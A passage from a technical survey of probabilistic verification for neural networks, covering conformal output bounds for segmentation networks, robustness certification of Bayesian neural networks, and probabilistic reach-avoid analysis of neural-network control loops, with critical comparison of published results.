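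The paper measures the correction at q = 0.01, where it averages 8% of the smallest observed value. For 1,000 neurons, an overall confidence of 99% would require q = 0.000005, which makes the correction about 2,000 times as large and the ranges too wide to tighten any bounds. The paper states that the certified radii meet the 99% level, but it is hard to see how they could have exceeded CROWN's with such a correction.

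Inside the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN, PT-LiRPA declared safe all eight problems that the original verifier had left undecided on two image benchmarks, and it cut the total time by about 70%. The method is not sound, so some of these verdicts could be false. A "safe" verdict excludes violations only if all of the estimated ranges were wide enough. The risk of a false verdict grows with each split because the method draws new samples for every part.

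### Conformal bounds for very large outputs

Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel of an image, so they have millions of outputs. The verification tool NNV normally computes sets of possible outputs with stars. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, explain that exact analysis can become intractable because its cost grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. NNV's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, a documentation page, adds the size of the output as a reason. For street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, a network may produce 256 × 512 × 19 scores, or about 2.5 million. NNV therefore also offers a method based on conformal inference, which turns samples into a range that is likely to contain the next observation. It has four steps:

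1. Run the network on a batch of random inputs, and record the average and a typical spread of each output.
2. Run it on a second batch. For each input, find the output that deviates most from its average, measured in units of its spread. This deviation is the input's score.
3. Take the second-largest score, R.
4. Return the box that extends R spreads from the average in every output.

With 8,000 inputs in the second batch, the box contains at least 99.9% of future outputs, with 99.7% confidence. If the box missed more than 0.1% of outputs, the probability that at most one of the 8,000 outputs fell outside it would be below about 9e⁻⁸, or 0.003. The single score is essential because, as Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, separate guarantees for each pixel become useless when combined. An image from the CamVid driving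 dataset has 691,200 pixels, so an error rate of 0.1% per pixel would allow hundreds of errors per image.

A box with millions of sides is usually much too large, because it ignores how the outputs vary together. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (2025) presented techniques to tighten it. NNV trains a small ReLU network to imitate the large one, computes a guaranteed output set for the small network, and uses the four steps only to bound the difference between the two. The star calculation runs out of memory when the noise affects many pixels, so Hashemi and colleagues replaced the small network with the convex hull of several thousand sampled outputs. Their method moves each new output to the nearest point of the hull and bounds the distance moved. On a CamVid network with 12.5 million parameters, an analysis took 18 minutes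 on average.

The result depends on the distribution from which the method draws perturbations. These papers call a pixel "robust" if its class stays the same throughout the computed set, but that set may miss 0.1% of random perturbations, and an attacker can choose one of those. Ladner and colleagues also note that NNV's conformal mode scales better to larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

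### Sampling and guaranteed bounds compared

Sampling is usually the better choice when ordinary accuracy is enough. On ACAS Xu network N₄,₃, the box-splitting algorithm PV took an hour to bound p between 1.12% and 1.75%. A million samples, which take under a second, give a narrower range with 99.99% confidence. The difference is larger for rare violations. Tran and colleagues found four violations in 10 million samples of N₁,₆, which implies p ≤ 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence. The guaranteed upper bound from zonotopes was 0.020.

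Sampling also doesn't require truncation or access to the weights, and it works with any architecture, including random networks. If the samples are run on the same hardware and software as the deployed network, the results include its rounding errors. BaB-prob also relies on Monte Carlo sampling but lacks several of these advantages.

A guaranteed bound cannot be wrong because of an unlucky sample, which matters most when there are many verdicts. Baluta and colleagues ran 36,971 combinations of network, image and noise level with an error rate of up to 1% each, so as many as 370 wrong answers would be within the stated guarantee. Guaranteed bounds don't accumulate errors in this way, and repeating the analysis cannot produce a false one. Splitting methods can also return regions in which all inputs are violations or none are, whereas a box from ε-ProVe may contain a mix.

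Sampling becomes impractical when the required probability is extremely small. Certifying p ≤ 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence takes 3 billion samples without a violation, and no finite number can show that p is zero. Activation-based estimates can handle rarer events but provide no confidence level. A worst-case proof over the whole input region can show that p is zero if the network is small enough for the proof to succeed.

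## Bayesian neural networks, where the weights are random

In most of the networks discussed so far, training fixes the weights and the randomness comes from the input. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, which represents the uncertainty about them that remains after training. Users can then see when a prediction is uncertain, for example when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

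Training starts from a prior distribution p(w) over the vector w of all weights and biases. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give the posterior distribution

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w),

where p(D | w) is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the data. To make a prediction, one averages the outputs of all these networks, weighted by the posterior.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network, so training methods approximate it. Variational inference fits a Gaussian, usually with independent weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces a finite sample of weight vectors from a random process whose long-run distribution is the posterior.

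### Two meanings of robustness

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties for a single prediction. Both refer to a set T of inputs, such as all images within ε of a given image, and a set S of safe outputs.

Probabilistic robustness is the probability

P_safe = P(f_w(x) lies in S for every x in T),

where w is drawn from the posterior. It combines a probability over the weights with a worst case over the inputs, so it needs no input distribution. The remainder, 1 − P_safe, is the probability that a randomly drawn network violates the property somewhere in T.

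Decision robustness requires the averaged prediction to lie in S for every x in T. For a classifier, this usually means that the correct class has the highest average score throughout T.

Neither property implies the other. Suppose the posterior consists of ten equally likely networks, and each is wrong on a different one of ten inputs. Then P_safe is 0, but nine of the ten networks are right on every input, so their average can be right on all ten. Now suppose there are two classes, and 90% of the networks give the correct class a score of 0.51 on all of T while the other 10% give it 0. Then P_safe is 0.9, but the average score is 0.459, so the decision is wrong on all of T.

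### Certifying boxes of weights

P_safe equals the posterior mass of all weight vectors whose networks are safe on the whole of T. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, bound it from below by finding parts of this safe set:

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior, and put a box around it that extends a chosen number of standard deviations in each direction.
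2. Propagate the input set T and the weight box through the network together, with intervals or linear bounds.
3. Keep the box if the resulting output bounds lie inside S. Every network in the box is then safe on every input in T.
4. Repeat, and make the boxes that were kept disjoint.
5. Add up their posterior masses, each of which is a product of one-dimensional probabilities if the weights are independent.

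Step 2 differs from ordinary bound propagation because each term of a weighted sum is a product of two uncertain numbers. If the weight lies in [a, b] and the incoming value in [c, d], their product lies between the smallest and the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. For a weight in [−1, 2] and a value in [1, 3], the four products are −1, −3, 2 and 6, so the term lies in [−3, 6].

Linear bounds need an extra relaxation, because the product Wz is not linear when both factors vary. If W_L and z_L are the lower ends of their ranges, (W − W_L)(z − z_L) is never negative, and multiplying it out gives

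Wz ≥ W_L z + z_L W − W_L z_L.

A similar inequality bounds the product from above. The results are linear functions of the inputs and the weights together.

A small example, adapted from Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, shows the whole calculation. The network is f(x) = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁x)), with w₁ and w₂ independent and standard normal, T = [0, 1], and outputs up to 1 are safe. A network is unsafe only if both weights are positive and their product exceeds 1, so P_safe is 0.948. Interval bounds prove these three boxes safe:

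| w₁ | w₂ | Bounds on the output | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−4, 1] | [−4, 1] | [0, 1] | 0.708 |
| [−4, 0] | [1, 4] | 0 | 0.079 |
| [1, 4] | [−4, 0] | 0 | 0.079 |

They overlap only at their edges, so P_safe is at least 0.866.

### The first experiments and an error in the code

In 2020, Wicker and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden neurons and reported lower bounds between 0.970 and 0.9999 for four properties. Linear bounds gave slightly higher values than intervals but took about five times as long. On MNIST, they reported that the bound for a network with two layers of 512 neurons came within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks.

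These figures are unreliable. Batten and colleagues found that the published algorithm is correct but that the accompanying code computes the mass of the boxes differently. The code merges the intervals from all the safe boxes for each weight separately, then multiplies the resulting probabilities. This also counts combinations of intervals that no box contains and that nobody has proved safe. In the example above, the merged interval is [−4, 4] for both weights, so the code would give a "lower bound" of 0.9999, although P_safe is 0.948.

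With the calculation corrected, the average bound for the MNIST network with two layers of 512 neurons is 22%.

### Why many weights are a problem

The mass of a box shrinks exponentially with the number of weights. The table shows this mass for a box centred on the mean, with independent Gaussian weights.

| Box extends to | 1,000 weights | 5,000 weights | 100,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.067 | 0.0000013 | below 10⁻¹¹⁷ |
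| 4 standard deviations | 0.939 | 0.729 | 0.0018 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.944 |

An MNIST classifier with a single layer of 128 neurons has about 100,000 weights. Adding more boxes of the same size doesn't help, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights. Boxes around random draws also contain much less probability mass than a box around the mean. With 5,000 weights, a box that extends three standard deviations either side of a random draw contains an average mass of about 10⁻⁷⁵.

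In the table, widening the box from three to five standard deviations recovers nearly all of the mass, but it also loosens the output bounds. Independent deviations in the weights mostly cancel out, like independent pixel noise, but the bounds must allow for all of them pushing the output in the same harmful direction. For a neuron that sums 784 inputs of equal size, a box of four standard deviations allows the sum to shift by 112 of its own standard deviations.

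The method therefore works best when the weights have very little randomness. According to Batten and colleagues, the weights of the MNIST networks from 2020 have standard deviations of about 0.00001. With pixel values between 0 and 1, moving every weight by up to four standard deviations from its mean shifts a first-layer preactivation by at most about 0.03. A certificate for such a network guarantees little more than one for an ordinary network with the mean weights.

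### Growing the boxes

Batten and colleagues look for a few large boxes instead of many small ones. Their first algorithm starts with a small box around a sampled weight vector and enlarges it step by step until the proof fails. The second uses the gradient of the safety margin with respect to each weight to extend the box further in directions that increase the margin or leave it unchanged. A lopsided box can hold more mass. In the example above, the largest box centred on zero that interval bounds can prove safe is [−1, 1] for both weights, with a mass of 0.466, while the box [−4, 1] for both has a mass of 0.708.

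The next table gives the average lower bound on P_safe, in percent. All three methods had the same limit on bound-propagation calls per image.

| Network | ε | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST, 1 layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 512 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
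| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 50, wider posterior | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 150, wider posterior | 0.001 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

The gain is largest for networks with one hidden layer. For the network with two layers of 50 neurons, whose weights have standard deviations of about 0.001, the bound rises from 58.6% with fixed boxes to 71.8% with gradient guidance. The bound can depend heavily on the shape of the box. For one CIFAR-10 image, gradient guidance raised it from 36.5% to 97.8%. In the last row, ε = 0, so the image is unchanged. The uncertainty in the weights of the last three layers is enough to keep the average bound at 35.6%, although the network classifies 72% of images correctly.

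From the same sampled weights, the first algorithm always does at least as well as fixed boxes, because it can start from the fixed box. Batten and colleagues state that this also holds for the gradient-guided version. But that version starts from a larger box and keeps nothing if that box fails, so it can do worse, although it never did in these averages.

### Upper bounds and averaged predictions

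The same boxes can also bound P_safe from above. If every network in a box violates the property somewhere in T, P_safe is at most 1 minus the mass of the box. One violating input per network is enough, so Wicker and colleagues suggest in their 2023 paper that adversarial attacks, which search for such inputs, can improve the bound. In the example, let both weights lie in [1, 4]. The output range over all of T, [0, 16], doesn't establish a violation, but at x = 1 every network in the box outputs at least 1, which violates the property. The box has a mass of 0.025, so P_safe is at most 0.975.

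For decision robustness, a box need not be entirely safe or unsafe. The lower bound on the correct class's average score is the sum, over all boxes, of the box's mass times the lowest score the class can get in it. Weights outside the boxes count as a score of 0. If the boxes cover 73% of the posterior and the score is at least 0.9 in all of them, the average score is at least 0.657, so the decision is right. The upper bound uses a score of 1 outside the boxes. In regression, the output may have no upper limit, in which case the uncovered weights make this bound infinite.

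Wicker and colleagues applied these bounds to a collision-avoidance system of 40 networks, whose input space they divided into 1.8 million regions. They report that P_safe is above 0.98 in 74% of the regions and below 0.05 in 21%. These figures don't seem to follow from the stated settings. The paper describes using five boxes of 2.5 standard deviations for networks with Gaussian posteriors and, by its count, about 5,000 weights. Five such boxes have a total mass below 10⁻²⁶ by the paper's formula, so the lower bounds should be practically 0 and the upper bounds practically 1. The same doubt applies to the paper's other results for Gaussian posteriors.

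It doesn't apply to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, where the posterior is a finite list of weight vectors. Each "box" is then a single vector with a known probability, and certification means verifying ordinary networks one by one.

### Averaging layer by layer

*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) bounds the averaged prediction without using weight boxes. Working backwards from the output, it defines a function V(z) for each layer, which is the average final output when that layer's values are z. Weights in different layers are independent, so V for one layer is the average of the next layer's V over the weights in between.

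In the example, averaging ReLU(w₂h) over w₂ gives 0.399h for a hidden value h ≥ 0. Averaging 0.399 · ReLU(w₁x) over w₁ then gives 0.159x. The average output therefore never exceeds 0.159 on T, although 5.2% of the networks exceed 1 somewhere on T. A weight box extending four standard deviations on either side of the mean would allow outputs up to 16.

With more neurons, V has no simple formula, so the method encloses it between piecewise linear functions. For fixed z, each preactivation is Gaussian, and the average of a rectified Gaussian is the formula used in moment matching. This average is a convex function of z, so a tangent bounds it from below. Separate bounds cover the Gaussian tails, and the result holds for the whole approximate posterior. (The Gaussian mixtures described earlier also approximate networks with random weights, but for one fixed input at a time.)

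BNN-DP usually gave tighter bounds than a 2021 method by Berrada and colleagues, even though the earlier method covers only part of the posterior because it cuts off each weight's distribution. For example, a cutoff at three standard deviations keeps only 0.1% of the posterior for a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons. On data from a robot arm, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the average output was 0.97 with BNN-DP and 2,716 with the earlier method, for two hidden layers of 256 neurons. With three such layers, the BNN-DP gap grew to 69, so its bounds were hardly useful either. For MNIST classifiers with 64 neurons per layer, BNN-DP certified an average ε of 0.0150 with one hidden layer and 0.0032 with three, compared with 0.0102 and 0.0016 for the earlier method.

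The earlier method certified larger radii on convolutional networks. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, it certified a radius of 0.00122, compared with 0.00065 for the newer method. Adams and colleagues attribute the difference to the part of the posterior that the earlier method ignores, which grows with the size of the network.

### Sampling the weights

Random sampling avoids the problem of high-dimensional boxes. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) estimates probabilistic robustness with a chosen error and confidence level. The method repeatedly draws weights from the posterior, verifies each resulting ordinary network on all of T, and uses the fraction that are safe as the estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,060 networks are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 99% confidence, however many weights each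 has. If the verifier reaches no verdict on some networks, counting them as unsafe keeps the lower bound valid.

*Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) samples the inputs as well as the weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that an average can hide serious failures, so they bound the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share α of outcomes. For classifiers, they measure the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the classifier makes an error.

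On Fashion-MNIST with pixel noise of up to 0.1, the average was −0.19, which looks acceptable, but it rose to 0.44 over the worst half and 0.89 over the worst quarter. On MNIST, even the worst quarter averaged −0.999. Each figure has a margin of 0.1 at a stated confidence. Focusing on rarer outcomes takes more samples. For MNIST at 95% confidence, the full average takes 2,520 samples and the worst quarter takes 38,844. These numbers assume independent outputs. The paper combines a group of sampled inputs with a group of sampled weights, and if it reuses an input or a set of weights across combinations, the true confidence is lower.

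Zhang and colleagues also report that their sampling method gives tighter bounds than BNN-DP on MNIST, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 1.57, and takes 4 seconds instead of 25. But the two methods bound different quantities. BNN-DP bounds the averaged prediction for every input in T, including the worst one, and its bounds are certain. The sampling method bounds an average over random inputs, so an input chosen by an attacker can give a much worse result. The user also chooses the sampling method's gap, and can make it as small as desired by drawing more samples.

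### Which posterior the certificate covers

All of these results apply to the approximate posterior that the training method produced, and none of them bounds its distance from the exact posterior. A Gaussian with independent weights leaves out correlations between weights, and a finite sample may miss whole regions of plausible networks. A certificate of P_safe ≥ 0.95 therefore means that a network drawn from the approximation is safe with probability at least 95%, but the probability under the exact posterior could be lower.

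A decision-robustness certificate applies to the exact average of the predictions over the posterior, but with a Gaussian posterior, software usually averages the predictions of a limited number of randomly drawn networks. With 100 networks, the standard error of a class score can be as large as 0.05, so a decision certified by a smaller margin can still change from one run to the next.

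## Control loops with random disturbances

A network that steers a vehicle acts again and again, and each action changes the input it receives next. If xₜ is the state at step t (a position and speed, for example) and the controller π is the network, the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)) + wₜ,

where f describes the dynamics and wₜ is a random disturbance. The usual question is how likely the state is to enter a goal region G within N steps without first leaving a safe region S. This is the reach-avoid probability. For a collision-avoidance system there is no goal to reach, and one wants the probability of ever entering an unsafe region.

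### Why one-step bounds do not carry over

Suppose the state is safe with probability at least 0.99 at each of 100 steps. The violation probabilities add up to at most 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the resulting lower bound on the probability that the whole run is safe is 0. This bound can't be improved without further information. If every run is unsafe at exactly one step, chosen uniformly at random, then each step is safe with probability 0.99 but every run fails.

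A stronger one-step result would show that the next state is safe with probability at least 0.99 from every safe state, regardless of what happened earlier. The probabilities then multiply, so a 100-step run is safe with probability at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. This result requires noise that is independent from step to step. To guarantee 0.99 for the whole run, the probability per step must be about 0.9999.

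The input distribution also changes from step to step. A bound for a Gaussian input at the first step doesn't apply at the second, because the input has by then passed through the network and the dynamics. An analysis of the loop must therefore either cover every state that may occur or track the distribution.

### Working backwards over cells

Let Vₖ(x) be the reach-avoid probability from state x at step k. At the last step it is 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere. At earlier steps it is 1 in the goal region, 0 outside both regions, and in the safe region

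Vₖ(x) = average of Vₖ₊₁ over the random next state.

This recursion is exact if the noise is independent over time, because the distribution of future states then depends only on the current state. But it needs a value for every point of a continuous state space. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides the space into cells and computes one bound per cell.

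The bound is an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Unsafe cells get the value 1. For every other cell, a worst-case verifier finds all actions that the network might choose from states in that cell. The noise has finitely many outcomes, and each outcome moves the cell to a region that may overlap several cells. For each action, the calculation takes the largest bound among the overlapped cells for each outcome and averages these bounds, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The cell's new bound is the largest average across the actions. For example, if an outcome with probability 0.7 can lead to cells with bounds 0.01 and 0.05, and one with probability 0.3 can lead to cells with bounds 0.10 and 0.20, the average for that action is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.095.

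Taking the largest bound is sound, but the error builds up at every step. For example, if cells have width 1 and the state moves 0.1 to the right per step, with no noise, the cell [0, 1] moves to [0.1, 1.1]. This overlaps the next cell, so the analysis must allow for a move of one whole cell. After ten steps it allows for a move of ten cells, although the state has moved only the width of one.

Katz and colleagues applied the method to networks that advise a pilot to climb, descend or do nothing. Each of the nine possible previous advisories has its own network, which has four inputs (relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, and the time until they are within 500 feet horizontally) and five layers of 25 neurons. The other aircraft accelerates up, down or not at all with equal probability. The pilot follows the previous advisory, but accelerates in the wrong direction 20%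 of the time. A violation occurs if the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically when they come within 500 feet horizontally.

The next table shows the bound for encounters that start 40 seconds before that moment, with the other aircraft descending at a fixed 90 feet per second. For every row, the program had already split cells in which the network might choose more than one action.

| Further splitting | Cells | Time | Bound |
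|---|---|---|---|
| none | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| where bounds of possible next cells differ by over 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| by over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| by over 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| also where the bounds for different actions differ by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from finer transitions between cells. After the first round of splitting, uncertainty about the network's choice, which the verifier resolves, matters little by comparison.

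For the full problem, the bound on the probability of a near collision is 0.0605 over all starting states and 0.0473 if both aircraft are in level flight. The calculation took ten days on nine processor cores. Katz and colleagues also simulated 1,000 encounters from each of various starting points, and the bound was never below the simulated frequency. They describe the two curves as close, but on a scale from 1 down to nearly 0, a bound several times too high would still look close. A 6% chance of a near collision is far above what aviation would accept, even though it applies only to encounters in which the aircraft meet horizontally.

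The bound is still more informative than a worst-case analysis of the same kind of system. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) proved safety for bounded aircraft dynamics and found that relaxing those bounds can lead to potentially unsafe encounters, but it did not show how likely those encounters are.

### A Bayesian network as the model of the system

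Katz and colleagues know the dynamics. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, learn them from data, so f is a Bayesian neural network and the controller is an ordinary one. The noise is Gaussian and independent in each of the n state variables. They compute a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, again backwards over cells. For each safe cell, the algorithm

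1. chooses a target value v, the highest bound at the next step among nearby cells;
2. bounds the controller's action over the cell;
3. draws boxes of weights from the posterior, and bounds the next state for all states in the cell, all weights in the box, and all noise within a range that holds 99% of the probability per variable;
4. keeps a box if the next state can land only in cells whose bound is at least v;
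5. multiplies v by the posterior mass of the boxes it kept and by 0.99ⁿ.

The last factor accounts for noise outside the range and applies at every step. For a puck sliding on a plane, with two coordinates for position and two for velocity, it is 0.99⁴ = 0.961. Even with a perfect model and controller, the bound for a state 30 steps from the goal is therefore at most 0.30. A range that holds 99.99% of the noise would avoid most of this loss, raising the limit to 0.988, and is only about 1.5 times as wide.

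The table compares the certified bounds with frequencies from 100 simulated runs of the model. The starting states are close to the goal. For the last two columns, Wicker and colleagues trained the controller to increase the bound, which is possible because the bound is differentiable.

| Task | Simulated | Certified | Simulated, retrained | Certified, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, open plane | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
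| Car, zigzag between obstacles | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft, open space | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

Retraining narrowed the gap in all three tasks and also improved the puck's controller. But a certified average of 0.960 is so close to the one-step limit of 0.961 that most of the puck's starting states must be about one step from the goal. The results therefore provide little evidence about the full horizon of 30 steps. In a task with an obstacle, the certified probability was 0 for starting states directly behind the obstacle, although simulated runs from there reached the goal. The analysis of the largest system, a car with 25 state variables, covered only a single step.

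The method takes its weight boxes from the 2020 paper, and Batten and colleagues found that the code for that paper overstated the boxes' probability mass. If the 2021 experiments used the same code, the certified values are too high.

### A reachable set with a margin for noise

Methods that use cells become unmanageable beyond a handful of state variables. Two papers from 2024 avoid cells by working forwards. Their methods use any worst-case method to compute where the system could go without noise, then widen this set by a margin that bounds the stochastic deviation with probability 1 − δ. The stochastic deviation is the distance between a noisy trajectory and the noise-free one with the same start and external inputs.

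Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, make two assumptions. One step of the noise-free system makes two states at most L times as far apart, and the noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with some variance σ². All bounded noise with mean zero qualifies. With the constants from their experiments, the margin after t steps in n dimensions is

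r = √(Ψ · (8.0n + 2.3 ln(1/δ))), where Ψ = σ²(L²ᵗ − 1)/(L² − 1), or σ²t if L = 1.

The simplest way to get a margin would be to bound the noise at every step and assume that it always pushes in the same direction. The table compares the results for n = 2, σ = 0.1, 100 steps and δ = 0.001. The last row gives the exact radius for a linear system that multiplies the state by L and adds Gaussian noise.

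| | L = 0.95 | L = 1 | L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst direction at every step | 12.9 | 65 | 1,694 |
| Bound on the stochastic deviation | 1.8 | 5.6 | 231 |
| Exact, linear system | 1.2 | 3.7 | 153 |

With L = 1, the worst-direction margin grows in proportion to t, while the new margin grows in proportion to √t because independent disturbances partly cancel out. This is a standard result for linear systems. Nonlinear systems are harder to analyze because they distort the earlier noise at every step and can shift its mean.

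Let v be the deviation. For a fixed number λ, the proof tracks the average of exp(λ⟨u, v⟩) over all unit vectors u. This average depends only on the length of v and increases with it, so when L = 1 the dynamics cannot raise the average. The noise added at each step is independent of v, so it multiplies the average's expected value by at most exp(λ²σ²/2). After t steps the factor is at most exp(λ²σ²t/2), the same bound as for a single disturbance with variance σ²t. Rescaling the state extends the argument to other values of L. An earlier proof tracked only the average of ‖v‖² and used Markov's inequality, which would give a margin of 45 in the middle column.

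Guaranteeing a much smaller violation probability δ requires only a slightly larger distance from the unsafe region, because the distance depends on δ through a logarithm. If the noise-free path stays 5.6 away from the unsafe region, the violation probability after 100 steps is at most 0.001. At a distance of 8, it is below 10⁻⁹. Neither sampling nor the earlier Wasserstein bounds could easily certify a probability that small.

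The guarantee holds for each time separately. Replacing δ by δ/100 extends it to all 100 steps at once and raises the margin only from 5.6 to 6.5. This doesn't work in continuous time, where there are infinitely many moments. Jafarpour, Liu and Chen (2024) conclude in *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* that a vehicle with three state variables avoids all obstacles throughout five seconds with probability at least 99.9%. Their theorem proves this only for each moment separately, so the claim about the whole drive needs a further argument.

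The main discrete-time test is a fixed-wing drone with four state variables that follows a line for 200 steps, with δ = 0.0001. All 2,000 simulated flights stayed inside the computed region. A region of exactly the right size would also have contained nearly all of them, so the test could reveal only a badly wrong bound and doesn't measure how loose the bound is. Liu and colleagues estimated L from simulations in this example, so the result is also an estimate.

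None of the controllers in the two papers is a neural network. The theory allows one, but L must then bound how much one step of the whole loop can stretch distances. For example, in the system xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1u with the controller u = −x, each step shrinks distances to 0.9 times their size, so the margin stays bounded. Combining separate bounds for the system and the controller instead gives L = 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the margin grows without bound. Multiplying the norms of a network's weight matrices also gives too large a bound, and the overestimate is usually worse.

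### Probabilistic stars and temporal logic

The remaining methods propagate a distribution forward. ProbStar, which splits a Gaussian into polytopes on which a ReLU network is linear, extends to control loops if the controlled system is also linear. On each polytope, the state at every step is then a linear function of the starting state. In the published examples, the only randomness is in the starting state, which has a truncated Gaussian distribution.

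This makes it possible to compute the probability of an event that involves several times. Tran defines a temporal logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually" over a range of steps. "Always" intersects the sets for the individual steps and "eventually" takes their union. Because all constraints refer to the same starting state, the intersection keeps the dependence between steps, and the analysis never has to add up violation probabilities over time. Unions are harder. For overlapping sets S₁ and S₂,

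P(S₁ or S₂) = P(S₁) + P(S₂) − P(S₁ and S₂),

and the formula for m sets has 2ᵐ − 1 terms, about a billion for 30 sets. The largest single probability is a cheaper lower bound.

The test case is an adaptive cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. Tran and colleagues report that it satisfies one temporal property with probability 0.9512 at horizons of 10, 20, 30 and 50 steps. The longest run took 29 seconds, compared with 357 for an older tool that gives no probabilities but found the property true for every starting state in the set. The probability that four independent Gaussian variables all lie within 2.5 standard deviations of their means is also 0.9512. The reported figure therefore probably reflects only the truncation of the distributions at 2.5 standard deviations, and the loop may well satisfy the property with a probability close to 1.

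Another result can't be right as reported. Tran bounds the probability that the cars come too close at some point within T steps and remain too close for the next five. The bounds are 0.0190 and 0.0191 for T = 20, and 0.0121 and 0.0125 for T = 30. This probability can't fall as T grows, so at least one interval is wrong if both runs had the same starting distribution. A comparison with simulated frequencies would have exposed the problem, but neither source makes one for the cruise-control probabilities.

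### Gaussian mixtures in predictive control

A predictive controller plans its next N actions, carries out the first, and plans again from the new state. *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation* (Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri, August 2026) adds the requirement that the state satisfy the constraints with probability at least 0.99 at each planned step. The dynamics may be nonlinear. The noise is independent over time and follows a known mixture of Gaussians, so its distribution can have several peaks.

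As in the scheme of Adams and colleagues for random weights, the method alternates between points and mixtures, with a proven limit β on the Wasserstein distance to the true distribution. Here the noise, rather than the weights, turns the points back into a mixture. Because this noise also spreads the mass near the boundary of a constraint, β limits the error in the constraint's probability. For a linear constraint and noise with standard deviation σ in every direction,

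(error in the probability)² ≤ 0.80 β/σ.

The square makes this condition hard to meet. In the experiments σ is about 0.032, so an error of at most 0.01 would require β ≤ 0.000004. The experiments use three points, but even for a one-dimensional Gaussian, the best three-point approximation is 0.44σ away. If the dynamics preserve distances, the proven error bound already exceeds 0.59 at the second planned step. More points would reduce the bound, but the grids grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

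The experiments therefore test an approximation without a useful guarantee. Prattis and colleagues compared it with planners that use a single Gaussian or 20 sampled noise sequences. The table shows the average cost and the average size of the worst violation over 20 runs with two-peaked noise.

| Planner | Cost, 2 variables, N = 10 | Violation | Cost, 3 variables, N = 15 | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
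| Single Gaussian | 48.1 | 0.29 | 92.0 | 0.00 |
| 20 noise sequences | 42.6 | 0.17 | all runs failed | 0.16 |
| Mixture | 44.9 | 0.00 | 86.8 | 0.07 |

The mixture had no violations in the 20 runs of the first test, which shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of runs fail. In the second test it violated the constraint more than Prattis and colleagues expected. They point out that their theorem requires enough mixture components and covers a plan carried out to the end without replanning. It therefore doesn't cover the loop that actually runs, which replans.

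### Disturbances that persist

All of these methods except the probabilistic stars assume that new noise is drawn at every step, and their results can be badly wrong if a disturbance persists. In the example with L = 1, suppose the noise is a wind that is drawn once and held constant for all 100 steps. The margin of 5.6, which should fail with probability at most 0.001, then fails with probability 0.85.

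The collision-avoidance model also assumes that pilots accelerate the wrong way with probability 0.2, independently each second, so the probability of five wrong seconds in a row is 0.0003. If instead one pilot in five misreads the advisory and keeps going the wrong way, that probability rises to 0.2, and the bound of 0.0605 no longer applies.

Wicker and colleagues build the assumption into their model. Averaging over the posterior at every step amounts to drawing new weights each time. But the real system doesn't change from step to step, so an error in the learned dynamics repeats. Suppose half of the plausible networks predict a drift of 1 to the left per step and the other half predict a drift of 1 to the right. The state stays within 30 of its start for 100 steps with a probability above 99% if each step uses new weights, but it always leaves that range if every step uses the same weights.

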